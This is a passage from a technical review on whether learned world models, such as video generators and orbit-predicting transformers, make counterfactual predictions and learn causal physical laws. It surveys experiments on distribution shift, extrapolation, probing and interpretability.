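Contacts cause similar trouble because a tiny disturbance can determine whether a pusher touches a block. A test in a block-pushing simulation applied the correction with exact averages from the simulator, so errors in a learned network could not have affected the results. The correction explained 5.6%, −15.5% and −44.4% of the variance in three measures of the block's velocity, while predictions that ignored the outcome explained 20–39%. The method is therefore poorly suited to scenes like those in CLEVRER and CoPhy, where collisions determine most outcomes.

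The choice of quantities also matters. Correcting the boat's position is exact when the current is uniform. Even then, adding and subtracting whole images of the boat left a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat.

Ordinary data can reveal some of these problems in advance. The worn launcher's two outcomes are 6 apart at setting 3 but 2 apart at setting 1, which suggests that the disturbance scales with the action. But equal spreads don't guarantee that the method is safe. In the example with U and 1 − U, the outcomes are equally spread under both actions, yet under the second mechanism the correction gives four times the squared error of ignoring the outcome. To be confident in the correction, one needs to know how the disturbance enters the system, have a simulator, or try two actions while the same disturbance lasts.

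### Driving models that never see the outcome

Suppose a car pulls out of a side street during a recorded drive, and someone asks what the camera would have shown if the driver had accelerated. In the second or so before the other driver could react, the car would still have pulled out. Developers of video world models for driving often say their models can answer such questions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that these models receive only the new path and the frames before the change. Those inputs don't show that a car was about to appear, so the models predict the effect of an intervention rather than what would have happened on that drive.

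Zhang and colleagues tested two models, Vista and DrivingWorld, on 186 cases in the driving simulator CARLA. After 1.5 seconds of shared history, the simulator ran the next second three times: once along the original path with an event such as a car pulling out, once with the driver's speed changed and the same event, and once with the changed speed but no event. A model scores 1 if its video matches the changed-speed run with the event, 0 if it matches the run without the event, and 0.5 if it is equally similar to both. Using the image network DINOv2 to measure similarity, Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31.

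Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the missing evidence. Their program estimates the distance to everything in the recorded frames, builds a cloud of coloured points, and renders it from where the camera would have been on the new path. The world model then fills the gaps. Without retraining, the scores rose to 0.70 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld.

Nearly all of this gain came from moving the recorded pixels. When the program filled the gaps with the models' original predictions instead of new ones, the scores were already 0.68 and 0.67. The experiment is good evidence that the models had lacked information about the event, but it gives little evidence about whether they could reason with it. The task also leaves out a difficult part of real driving, because the other vehicles follow fixed scripts. Over a longer period, real vehicles would react to the change, and copying their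 recorded movements would be wrong.

The score also separates correct from incorrect footage only weakly. In a simpler version of the method, footage from the correct case scored 0.66 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld, while footage of a similar event from a different case scored 0.62 and 0.64. With Vista, a measure of visual difference separated the two much more clearly, at 0.23 for the correct footage and 0.56 for the wrong footage.

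The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) attributes cause-and-effect errors in such models to their reliance on statistical correlations. That may explain some errors, but even a model with perfect causal knowledge would fail to predict a car if nothing in its input indicated one.

### Replaying the noise in a video model

Video world models usually draw random noise as they generate each step. If a model generates two videos with different actions, some of the differences between them come from the noise. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes storing the noise from the first video and reusing it in the second from the moment the action changes. Because the model generated the first video, the noise is known exactly and doesn't have to be inferred.

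This makes some mistakes easy to find. If a robot turns left instead of right, a ball on the far side of the room should move exactly as before, unless the turn could have affected it. Ma and colleagues would use a simulator to run the scene both ways and mark the region that the change affects. They propose rewarding a model with

R = −(λ₁O + λ₂L),

where O measures how far the altered video differs from the simulator's altered run inside that region, L measures how much the model changed outside it, and the two weights set their relative importance. L has no meaning when the camera turns and the whole picture changes. So far, Ma and colleagues have illustrated the idea only in a small grid world and have reported no scores.

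Replaying the noise shows what the model would have generated, which may differ from what would have happened in the world. Ordinary training doesn't make a noise value represent the same disturbance under every action. The proposed reward could correct this by comparing the model's video with the simulator's altered run, so that training includes true counterfactual outcomes, as it did for CoPhyNet. For a recorded video of a real event, the noise would still have to be inferred.

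### Changed starts under the name of counterfactuals

Other recent work uses the word "counterfactual" for predictions that don't use an observed outcome. In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026), a world model predicts the results of several possible actions from the same history, without any later observations. These predictions are useful for planning, but they are about interventions rather than counterfactuals.

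*Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (2025) describes a system that converts a video into a structured description of the scene, edits the description and generates a new video from it. The system starts from what happened, but a hidden property such as an object's mass carries over to the new video only if the description includes it.

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) report large gains on what they call counterfactual prediction. They added a module to eight small world models, each of which summarises an image as a list of numbers. The module reorganises these numbers into variables linked by a causal diagram, which it learns in training with some help from the simulator's true states. In one test, three bodies attract each other by gravity. The simulator shifts one of them and calculates the next image,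 and the model must pick that image from a set that includes images from other episodes.

With the module, one model's share of correct first choices rose from 11% to 41%. The average across all eight models rose from about 12% to 24%, though another model did not improve. The test measures how well the models handle interventions, because they had to predict from a changed state without using an observed outcome to infer a hidden disturbance.

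It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the causal diagram. In a separate comparison by Ding, Lai and colleagues, their full method raised a model's score from 11.5% to 31.0%. When they bypassed the module but kept the rest of the training procedure, the model still scored 27.7%.

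## Distribution shift

A network may predict an altered scene badly because it learned the wrong causes or because it never saw a similar scene in training. The two problems often occur together, because an intervention breaks the usual links between variables. For example, the operator of the tilted table never pushes a ball at speed 2 when the table is level, but an experimenter who sets every ball's speed to 2 produces that combination half of the time.

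Correct predictions can also hide a wrong causal rule. Suppose the experimenter sets the speed to 1 on level tables and to 2 on sloping ones. These are interventions, but the rule D = 5 − V predicts every result correctly, even though it gets the effect of speed backwards. The altered runs match those in the logbook, so a network could pass this test by memorizing the logged runs.

### Four versions of the logbook

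We can tell these problems apart by separately varying whether the network sees the slope and whether the training runs include the combination being tested. Suppose again that, in the logbooks that include fast balls on level tables, the operator does the opposite of the usual habit on 5% of runs.

| | Fast balls on level tables in the logbook | No fast balls on level tables |
|---|---|---|
| Slope recorded: distance if someone sets V = 2 on a level table (truth: 6) | The data give 6 | 3, 4 and 6 all fit the data |
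| Slope not recorded: average distance if someone sets V = 2 on every table (truth: 4.5) | The best fit to the data is 3.15 | The best fit to the data is 3 |

If the logbook records the slope and includes the combination, the network can memorize the answer. Success then shows that the network fitted its data, which doesn't require knowledge of causes, while failure would suggest a basic problem, such as too little training.

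If the logbook records the slope but omits the combination, the network has to extrapolate. A wrong answer means it extrapolated with the wrong rule. The network would make the same mistake if the operator accidentally pushed a ball too hard, so the failure isn't specific to interventions. A right answer is more informative because it rules out D = 5 − V and D = 4 − T, although one right answer could be luck. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that success across many kinds of change would be much stronger evidence.

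If the logbook includes the combination but omits the slope, the problem is confounding. The network was trained on plenty of fast balls, so a wrong answer of 3.15 is not a failure to extrapolate. To answer 4.5, it would need other information, such as a note of who set each speed.

The original logbook doesn't record the slope and has no runs with the missing combination of slope and speed. Either gap could explain the wrong answer of 3, but adding the missing runs only reduces the error from 1.5 to 1.35. If the operator breaks the habit on a share p of runs, fast balls roll 3 + 3p on average. This equals the correct answer, 4.5, only when p is one half, because the speed then no longer depends on the slope. So when the slope is hidden, the combination must occur as often as it would if someone set the speed regardless of the slope.

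An agent solves both problems by choosing its own speeds at random, as in the coin-toss experiment. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether networks need such interaction or can learn enough from passively observed video.

### Video models outside their training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested extrapolation in a setting with no hidden causes. They simulated balls in two dimensions that move at a constant speed, fall along a curve or collide. A network received the first three frames, which show each ball's size and speed, and had to generate the rest of a 32-frame video. All the balls had the same density, so their sizes revealed their masses. The simulator chose sizes and speeds independently, so there was no confounding.

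The networks were *diffusion models*, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Kang and colleagues trained networks with 22 million to 310 million parameters from scratch, on 30,000 to 3 million videos. The balls in training had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4. The tests used new videos from the same ranges, and others with balls that were smaller, larger, slower (below 0.8) or faster (4.5 to 6).

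Larger networks and more data gave better predictions inside the training range. For balls moving at a constant speed, the average error in speed fell from 0.022 for the smallest network and dataset to 0.012 for the largest. Measuring the speed from a perfect video gives an error of 0.010, so there was little left to improve.

Outside the range, the 310-million-parameter network's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error inside the range. Using more training data or a larger network did not consistently reduce the error. A network with 90 million parameters had an error of 0.433 when trained on 30,000 videos, 0.328 on 300,000 and 0.358 on 3 million. A 456-million-parameter network did no better.

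Kang and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the errors outside the range. To test whether the networks couldn't measure the balls accurately enough from the images, they gave a network the exact starting values as numbers. Its errors outside the range became slightly larger, and describing the values in words made them much larger. To test whether the networks needed experience of ordinary video, they took Stable Video Diffusion, a model already trained on internet videos, and trained it further on the simulated balls. Its error was 0.051 inside the range and 0.908 outside it, both larger than those of a network trained from scratch.

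Size and speed were visible and unconfounded, so these failures don't show that the networks confused correlation with causation. The networks also may not have learned a general law of motion, despite their near-perfect scores inside the range. If 30,000 training videos were spread evenly over the ranges of size and speed, every test speed inside the range would be within about 0.01 of a training speed, and a network could do well by copying the speed of its nearest example.

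### Imitating the nearest example

Several further experiments suggest that the networks did something like this. In one, Kang and colleagues trained a network only on speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4. When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a speed between these ranges, the network tended to speed the ball up or slow it down towards the training speeds. This violates the law of inertia, which every training video obeyed. The effect shrank when they narrowed the gap between the ranges, or filled in part of it without increasing the number of videos.

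A collision involves two starting speeds, so it can be plotted as a point on a graph. Kang and colleagues removed square regions of this graph from the training data. The network predicted collisions well in removed squares surrounded by training examples, but made large errors beyond the outer edge of the examples.

In another experiment, all the training balls moved at speeds from 2.5 to 4. A network trained only on balls moving right made slower balls move too fast, but still to the right. When the training data also included mirror images of the videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had matched it to a training video of a ball moving the other way.

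They also tested which features determine the match. They trained a network on videos of red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed its shape. The training videos fit both "objects keep their shape" and "blue objects are square". In similar experiments with other pairs of features, the network was most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, speed and shape.

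The order may reflect how many pixels each feature affects. Turning a blue ball into a blue square changes only the corners, while turning it red changes every pixel of the ball. When Kang and colleagues used red rings and blue balls, so that changing the shape also affected many pixels, the model no longer always preserved colour over shape. It could turn a red ring into either a red ball or a blue ring.

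### New combinations of familiar objects

The networks did better when the objects were familiar and only the combination was new. In the simulator behind the PHYRE puzzles, Kang and colleagues put a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object into each scene. They kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

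| Combinations in training | Videos in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Even the six combinations included every pair of object types, so training on every pair was not enough. Network size also mattered. A smaller network trained on all 60 combinations produced abnormal videos 24% of the time.

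Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations and not just the amount of data. This experiment increased both together, so it can't fully separate their effects, but the experiment with the gap in speeds did keep the number of videos fixed. The judges also assessed only whether a video looked physically possible, so a video could pass while showing a different outcome from the simulator's.

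### Replies since 2024

The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) still lists imitation of the closest training example, the behavior Kang and colleagues found, among the current limits of video models. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that video models learned to reproduce physical laws to varying degrees but failed on unseen poses and scenes. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that models generally do worse when a scene involves several laws in succession than when it involves only one. With several laws, the model has to use the position and speed produced under one law as the starting point for the next.

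Rewarding a network for following a known physical law can help it extrapolate. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes further training that rewards a video model for motion that follows Newton's laws, such as constant acceleration under gravity. The researchers then tested the model on higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and different friction than this training included. It made smaller errors than versions trained in other ways, including ordinary further training on example videos. But the reward contains the law, so the result doesn't show that a network can find the law by predicting videos.

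*LaWM* (2026) tests a network with principles of mechanics built into it. The researchers trained it on real videos covering one range of a measured quantity, such as the length of a pendulum, and tested it outside that range. When all the networks received the same tracked positions, theirs was the most accurate on four of five tests, by a modest margin. Its advantage was much larger when each system had to track the objects itself. On pendulum length, for example, its error was 0.386, against 0.839 for a competitor called FVIN. Most of the difference came from the competitors' tracking, which worked poorly outside the training range. A network can therefore fail on an unfamiliar scene because it tracks the objects poorly, even if its model of motion would still work.

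Extrapolation is also easier in some tasks than in others. *V-JEPA-LM* trained models to compare speeds in videos with speed ratios of 1, 2 or 3. The four-billion-parameter model answered 97.2% of questions correctly for a ratio of 1.6, 100% for 2.5 and 99.4% for 4, which is outside the training range. The models had to recognise a difference in speed, whereas Kang and colleagues' networks had to continue the motion.

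### Visible and hidden weights

In *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ke, Didolkar and colleagues varied visibility and novelty separately. In their simulation, an agent moves blocks around a grid, and a heavier block can push a lighter one but not the reverse. A network must predict the next state from an image and an action.

In one version, darker blocks are heavier, so a block's shade indicates its weight and a network could apply the rule to new shades. In another, the blocks have different colours, such as red and green, that don't indicate which is heavier. The table shows how often the prediction was closer to the correct state than to any other state in a large collection. The network is *modular*, with a separate component for each object.

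| Version | Three blocks, 1 step ahead | Three blocks, 10 steps ahead | Five blocks, 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade shows weight, familiar shades | 98.7% | 90.6% | 52.4% |
| Shade shows weight, new shades | 85.0% | 45.8% | 55.6% |
| Colour doesn't show weight | 96.6% | 31.0% | 50.9% |

With three blocks, new shades halved the ten-step score even though the weights were still visible. If the test had also involved an unfamiliar intervention, someone might have mistaken this drop for a lack of causal knowledge. Hiding the weights reduced the score further. With five blocks, the three scores were about the same, so the pattern may not hold in general.

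The version with hidden weights is also harder because the first action always moves the heaviest block, the second action the next heaviest, and so on. A network that hasn't learned the order of weights can't predict which block will move. When Ke and colleagues gave the blocks fixed shapes that revealed the order, the ten-step score for three blocks rose from 31.0% to 66.1%. Even without these shapes, the weights weren't strictly hidden, because each colour always had the same place in the order and a network could memorise it.

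High prediction scores could be misleading too. Ke and colleagues used the networks to plan moves towards a target arrangement ten random moves away. The modular network that scored 90.6% on prediction reached the target only 7% of the time. Another network, which modelled interactions between pairs of objects, scored 72.1% but reached it 66% of the time.

In a related simulation, changing one object's colour could change the colours of others. Networks scored very well when the objects' positions varied between episodes, but Ke and colleagues found that a network could identify the correct state from positions and shapes alone, without learning which objects affected which. When they kept the positions the same in every episode, scores fell sharply.

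### Changing one detail in a prompt

Large commercial video models are harder to test because outsiders don't know what they trained on. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a model one real image and two descriptions that differ in a single physical detail. In a driving scene, for example, the car accelerates gently in one description and as hard as possible in the other. The descriptions don't mention the outcome, so the model has to predict how far the car goes.

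The test has 319 such pairs, based on recordings of cars and robot arms. Each pair shares an image and most of its text, which keeps the scene fixed. A vision-language model compares the two videos and checks whether they show different actions, follow the laws of physics, keep the same background and have outcomes that differ in the right way. It agreed with human judges on 82% of decisions, close to the 84% agreement between humans.

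The best of nine models, Grok Imagine, passed 51.7% of these checks on average, and the four open models averaged about 28%. These averages are inflated for models that don't respond to the change, because two identical videos would pass the background check. HunyuanVideo-1.5, for example, averaged 27.0% but produced the right difference in outcome only 10.7% of the time, compared with 45.1% for Grok Imagine.

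The success rate also depended on what changed:

| What differs between the descriptions | Right difference in outcome |
|---|---|
| Force or degree of an action | 40.4% |
| Where the action is applied | 30.9% |
| Material or medium | 23.9% |
| Obstacles | 15.5% |
| Timing of actions | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | 14.2% |

For changes to an object's mass, the rate was only 7.4%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond more to visually obvious changes than to hidden physical properties. The descriptions stated the change, so the models had the information they needed. But the results could also arise because dramatic changes in speed are common in ordinary videos, or because subtle effects of friction are harder for a judge to see. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and Cai and colleagues say they did not trace the failures to particular causes in the training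 data.

Two videos can each look right while the difference between them is wrong, but this wasn't the main source of failure. The difference in outcome was wrong in only 8.3% of the 314 cases where both videos passed every individual check. Most failures therefore involved at least one video that was faulty on its own, for example because it didn't show the requested action.

### Small changes that reverse the outcome

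*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the picture instead of the description. A box with 46% of its length over the edge of a table will stay there, while one with 54% over the edge will fall. The two images look almost the same, so one is unlikely to be much more familiar to a model than the other. A model passes only if its videos show the right outcome for both.

The best of 11 video models, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3% of pairs on average across real and simulated scenes, compared with 25% for random guessing. On simulated scenes, no model passed more than 5.3%. As with Krojer and colleagues' video pairs, a model gets no credit for a pair if it gives the same outcome twice. Luo and colleagues also counted unclear videos as wrong.

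A model that reacted to every small change might pass some pairs by accident. Luo and colleagues therefore used sets of four images with equal steps between them, such as overhangs of 38%, 46%, 54% and 62%. Only the middle step should change the outcome. The video models changed their predictions about as often at the other steps as at the middle one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words from the same images, changed its prediction at 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others.

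This control makes it hard to blame the failures on the size of the visual change, but it doesn't show that the models were wrong about causes. When Luo and colleagues told the best video model what would happen, its score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so it could often draw the right outcome. A program-writing AI agent that measured the images came close to the true tipping points, and adding a physics engine to its measurements changed only 4 of 761 predictions. So the images contained the necessary information, and the physics was easy given the measurements. The video models may have failed because they didn't measure precisely enough, or didn't use the measurements when generating the motion.

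Kang and colleagues had seen a simpler case of this. When a ball was almost exactly as wide as a gap, their networks sometimes generated a believable video with the wrong outcome. Imprecise measurement, like confounding and poor extrapolation, could therefore make a network fail a test with an altered scene.

### Which gaps the tests cover

The following table sorts some of the tests by the same two questions as the four logbooks.

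| | Combination covered in training | Combination missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant properties visible | Kang and colleagues, inside the range; Ke and colleagues, familiar shades | Kang and colleagues, outside the range; Ke and colleagues, new shades |
| Some relevant property hidden | CoPhy | CRIPP-VQA, scenes with a new mass |

What-If World and the Flip Test can't be assigned to a column because the models' training data are mostly unknown. CoPhy doesn't test confounding because its hidden values are disturbances that need not be confounders. Dasgupta and colleagues' agents faced hidden confounders, but in numerical systems rather than physical scenes.

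### Separating novelty from causal error

A test can separate the two causes of failure by comparing altered scenes with ordinary scenes that are just as unfamiliar. Suppose a network has trained only on four-block towers. Its predictions are off by 4 centimetres on new four-block towers and by 10 centimetres when someone removes a block. If it is off by 9 centimetres on ordinary three-block towers, unfamiliarity can account for about 5 of the 6 extra centimetres. If it is off by only 4 centimetres on those towers, the extra error comes from how it handles the removal.

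To make this comparison, researchers need a measure of how unfamiliar a test scene is, such as its distance from the nearest training scene. The measure should include appearance as well as physical quantities, because Kang and colleagues' networks matched objects by colour before speed.

Existing tests use related controls. In *LikePhys* (2025), each pair of simulated videos has the same objects, lighting and camera angle, but only one video obeys the laws of physics. The test checks whether a video model assigns a higher likelihood to that one. This controls for appearance but not for how common the motion is, since physically impossible motion is also rare in training videos. *Motion Without State* (2026) keeps the law and the starting state fixed and changes the track a ball rolls along. Some pairs of tracks are identical for the first 40 centimetres, so the ball should move the same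 way on both over that stretch.

Another approach is to produce the same altered scene twice, once by an intervention and once in the ordinary course of events. In the tilted-table example, the operator might push a ball at speed 2 by mistake when the table is level, or an experimenter might set that speed on purpose. The ball rolls 6 either way. If a network that is given the slope predicts the wrong distance in both cases, it has extrapolated badly. If it is wrong only when the experimenter sets the speed, it has mishandled the intervention.

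When the slope is hidden, the correct prediction depends on who chose the speed. With the operator who breaks the habit on 5% of runs, a fast ball should roll 3.15 on average if the operator chose the speed and 4.5 if the experimenter did. A network given this information as input should change its prediction accordingly. If it predicts 3.15 in both cases, it is treating the experimenter's choice as evidence about the slope. Unfamiliarity with fast balls can't explain that mistake, because its training data include many of them.

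A simulator makes this comparison easy for more complicated scenes. Researchers can change an object's speed partway through a run, save the complete state just after the change, and start a new run from it. From that point on, the physics engine will produce the same motion in both runs. Researchers can then show a network either the whole video or only the frames after the change. If those frames show all the relevant properties, the correct prediction is the same. A network that does well with only the later frames but badly with the whole video can predict the altered scene, so its mistake must come from how it uses the change or the events before it.

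## Whether accurate prediction means the law was learned

Kang and colleagues' networks predicted familiar motion almost perfectly, yet changed the speed of unfamiliar balls to match their training videos. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a law. Researchers have looked for better evidence in what trained networks contain and what they can reuse, with three kinds of test:

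- A **probe** is a simple predictor, such as the linear decoders that Butkus and Kriegeskorte used to read causal weights from a network's activations. If it works on new examples, the information is present, but the network may not use it.
- An **edit** changes the activations while the network runs, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte did when they overwrote one of those weights. If the output changes as it should, the network uses that information.
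- A **transfer test** trains the network a little further on a new task that depends on the same law. If it learns the task quickly and correctly, what it learned before is general enough to reuse.

A probe alone can mislead, because quantities are often correlated. In the operator's logbook, for example, the slope always equals the speed minus 1. A probe could read the slope perfectly from a network that receives only the speed and has learned the wrong rule, D = 5 − V.

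Failed tests are also ambiguous. A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, an edit can produce activations that never normally occur, and further training can damage what a transfer test is meant to measure.

### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies far beyond orbits. The gravitational force between two bodies is

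F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had also learned this law.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict each planet's next position from 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

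Vafa and colleagues then applied what they call an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to infer some rules rather than others from limited data. Despite its name, the method is a transfer test:

1. Choose the quantities that matter according to the law, known as the *state*. For an orbit, these are the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses.
2. Invent 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output is a different simple function of the state.
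3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset, then have every copy predict the outputs for new orbits.
4. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

For two points x and x′ on these orbits, they measure how alike the network's outputs are:

I(x, x′) = −average of (m(x) − m(x′))²,

where m is a trained copy and the average covers all the copies. If the network relies on the state, pairs that get similar outputs from the oracle should also get similar outputs from the network. This was often not the case. The network gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

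They also trained the network to output the force itself. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

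Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas found by symbolic regression are weak evidence for that, because the method returns a formula even when no simple one fits well. They are better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law.

Networks trained on the board game Othello offer a possible explanation. The move they ranked highest was legal more than 99% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained them further to predict the position of every piece, they often gave a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Predicting legal moves had required only some of the information about the board. That information also helped with another task. After further training to predict which player had more pieces, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time,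 compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. Newer models may do better. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the question was whether AI models had so far moved from predictions to world models, not whether they could.

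### Whether the orbits contained the answer

Part of the force test required predicting the strength of the force, which the orbits barely reveal. A planet ten times as heavy is pulled with ten times the force but follows almost the same path around a much heavier sun. No network could therefore work out the planet's mass, or the strength of the force on it, from its positions alone. The oracle had an advantage because it received the masses.

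Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the further training. A network that had learned the law could use them to set the scale for that system and calculate the other forces from distance.

Two other tests in the paper avoid the problem. The first, on our solar system, rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses. The original network's forces were still poor. The second test trained a new network on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, so that both bodies move noticeably and their motion reveals both masses. That network's predictions gave the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ. Missing information therefore can't explain the whole failure.

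### Ellipses or forces

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that apparent failures to learn physics often come from the further training, which can distort what the network had learned. It proposes leaving the network unchanged, reading physical quantities from it with linear probes, and searching for formulas that connect them. Vafa and colleagues had avoided ordinary probes because several different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which one the network uses. So even if a frozen network contains the right quantities, it may not use them when it learns a new task.

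*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, starting with a random embedding, rather than giving the network coordinates as numbers. The network therefore had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001.

The network learned only a rough map of the coordinates. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover the coordinates from the embeddings, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clusters. A network with such a poor map can't accurately calculate distance, which the force depends on.

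In smaller experiments with points moving back and forth along a line, the unexplained share followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. With ten times as many bins, a network would need about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. This happens because small errors build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, sometimes until the predicted planet falls into the sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks less sensitive to such errors, and they then predicted better than networks that used bins.

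Even so, a network that saw 100 past positions did not represent forces precisely. The solution was to show it only two. Newton's law gives the acceleration a, and for a short time step h the next position is approximately

r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) + a(t)h².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Nothing earlier than r(t − h) is needed. Liu and colleagues probed both networks for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse:

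| Past positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lower prediction error here would have meant choosing the one that represented force less precisely.

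The experiment is good evidence that encoding and context affect what a network learns, but its task was easier than the original. Every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so two positions were enough to determine the next. In Vafa and colleagues' data the sun's mass varied, and a network would need at least a third position to infer it. The two-position network also could hardly predict well without calculating the acceleration. Probes can't show that it would apply the force to a new task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network doesn't output Newton's equations and that they had to know what to look for.

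Another remedy is to teach the network a physical quantity directly. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) reports that training a network to predict angular momentum, which stays constant in an orbit, improved its forecasts and kept the momentum steadier than in a network that received only positions. When both networks also received velocities and masses, the momentum was no steadier.

Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that no single world model is correct when the only task is to predict orbits. People, for example, can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations. More varied tasks would favour a model based on forces, because fitting ellipses fails for chaotic motion.

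An intervention could distinguish the two networks. Suppose a collision knocks a planet onto a new orbit halfway through the record. Two consecutive positions after the collision still determine the next one, so the Newtonian network should predict it correctly. A network that fits one ellipse to all 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, unless its training had included such collisions. Changing only the planet's starting position might not distinguish the networks, because both could predict the resulting orbit correctly.

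### Motion inside video networks

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for physical quantities in networks trained on ordinary video. They studied VideoMAE V2 and Meta's V-JEPA 2, which both learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. VideoMAE V2 reconstructs the missing pixels, while V-JEPA 2 predicts a summary of the missing region.

The team simulated a ball rolling in eight directions at seven speeds and trained linear probes on each layer. The probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers. They could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network.

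The ability to tell possible from impossible events appeared at the same depth. In the impossible videos, an object might vanish, change shape or suddenly reverse its path. Probes on early layers of V-JEPA 2 had close to chance accuracy, while those just past a third of the way through the network were right about 85–95% of the time. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output, so testing only the final layer would underestimate how well the network distinguishes the two kinds of event.

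To find out how the network produces this information, Joseph and colleagues blocked some of the attention in layers about a third of the way through the network, so that it could no longer directly compare each patch of video with patches close to it in space or time.

| Attention blocked | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | Recognising objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
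| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby places and moments | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

After the damage, the network recognised objects in still photographs almost as well as before. This is good evidence that it uses local comparisons to work out motion, and that the damage did not simply make it worse at everything.

They then tried to change the direction itself. Altering the activations along the line found by a single probe had little effect, because the network stores direction redundantly across dozens of features. Altering them along the lines found by 20 probes worked much better. The direction decoded by a separate probe, trained on other videos, was on average 11.9° from the target of 90°, compared with 82.9° before the edit.

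This shows that the edit changed the stored direction, not only the readings of the probes used to make it. But the score comes from another probe rather than from a forecast by V-JEPA 2, so it doesn't show that the network would now predict the ball moving in the new direction. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's edit was a stronger test in this respect because it changed the network's answer to a question.

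Joseph and colleagues conclude that the networks don't work like a physics engine, which would keep a few variables and reuse them for every task. One of their reasons is that the features used to read direction overlap with those used to judge whether an event is possible no more than random sets of features would. This is weaker evidence than they suggest. A program can calculate a ball's distance from its speed and store the two separately, and a network could do the same. One could test for reuse by editing the direction in the network and checking whether its judgement of what is possible changes.

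### Rewinding a simulation

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interphyre, a simulator for two-dimensional physics puzzles. Interphyre can save a scene at a chosen event, such as a collision, and continue from there both with and without a single change. Researchers can then compare the two outcomes with a language model's activations while the model reasons about the puzzle.

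In one puzzle, a red ball lands on a catapult and launches a green ball towards a basket. In one version of the scene, the green ball bounces off a black ball into the basket, and in another it flies straight in.

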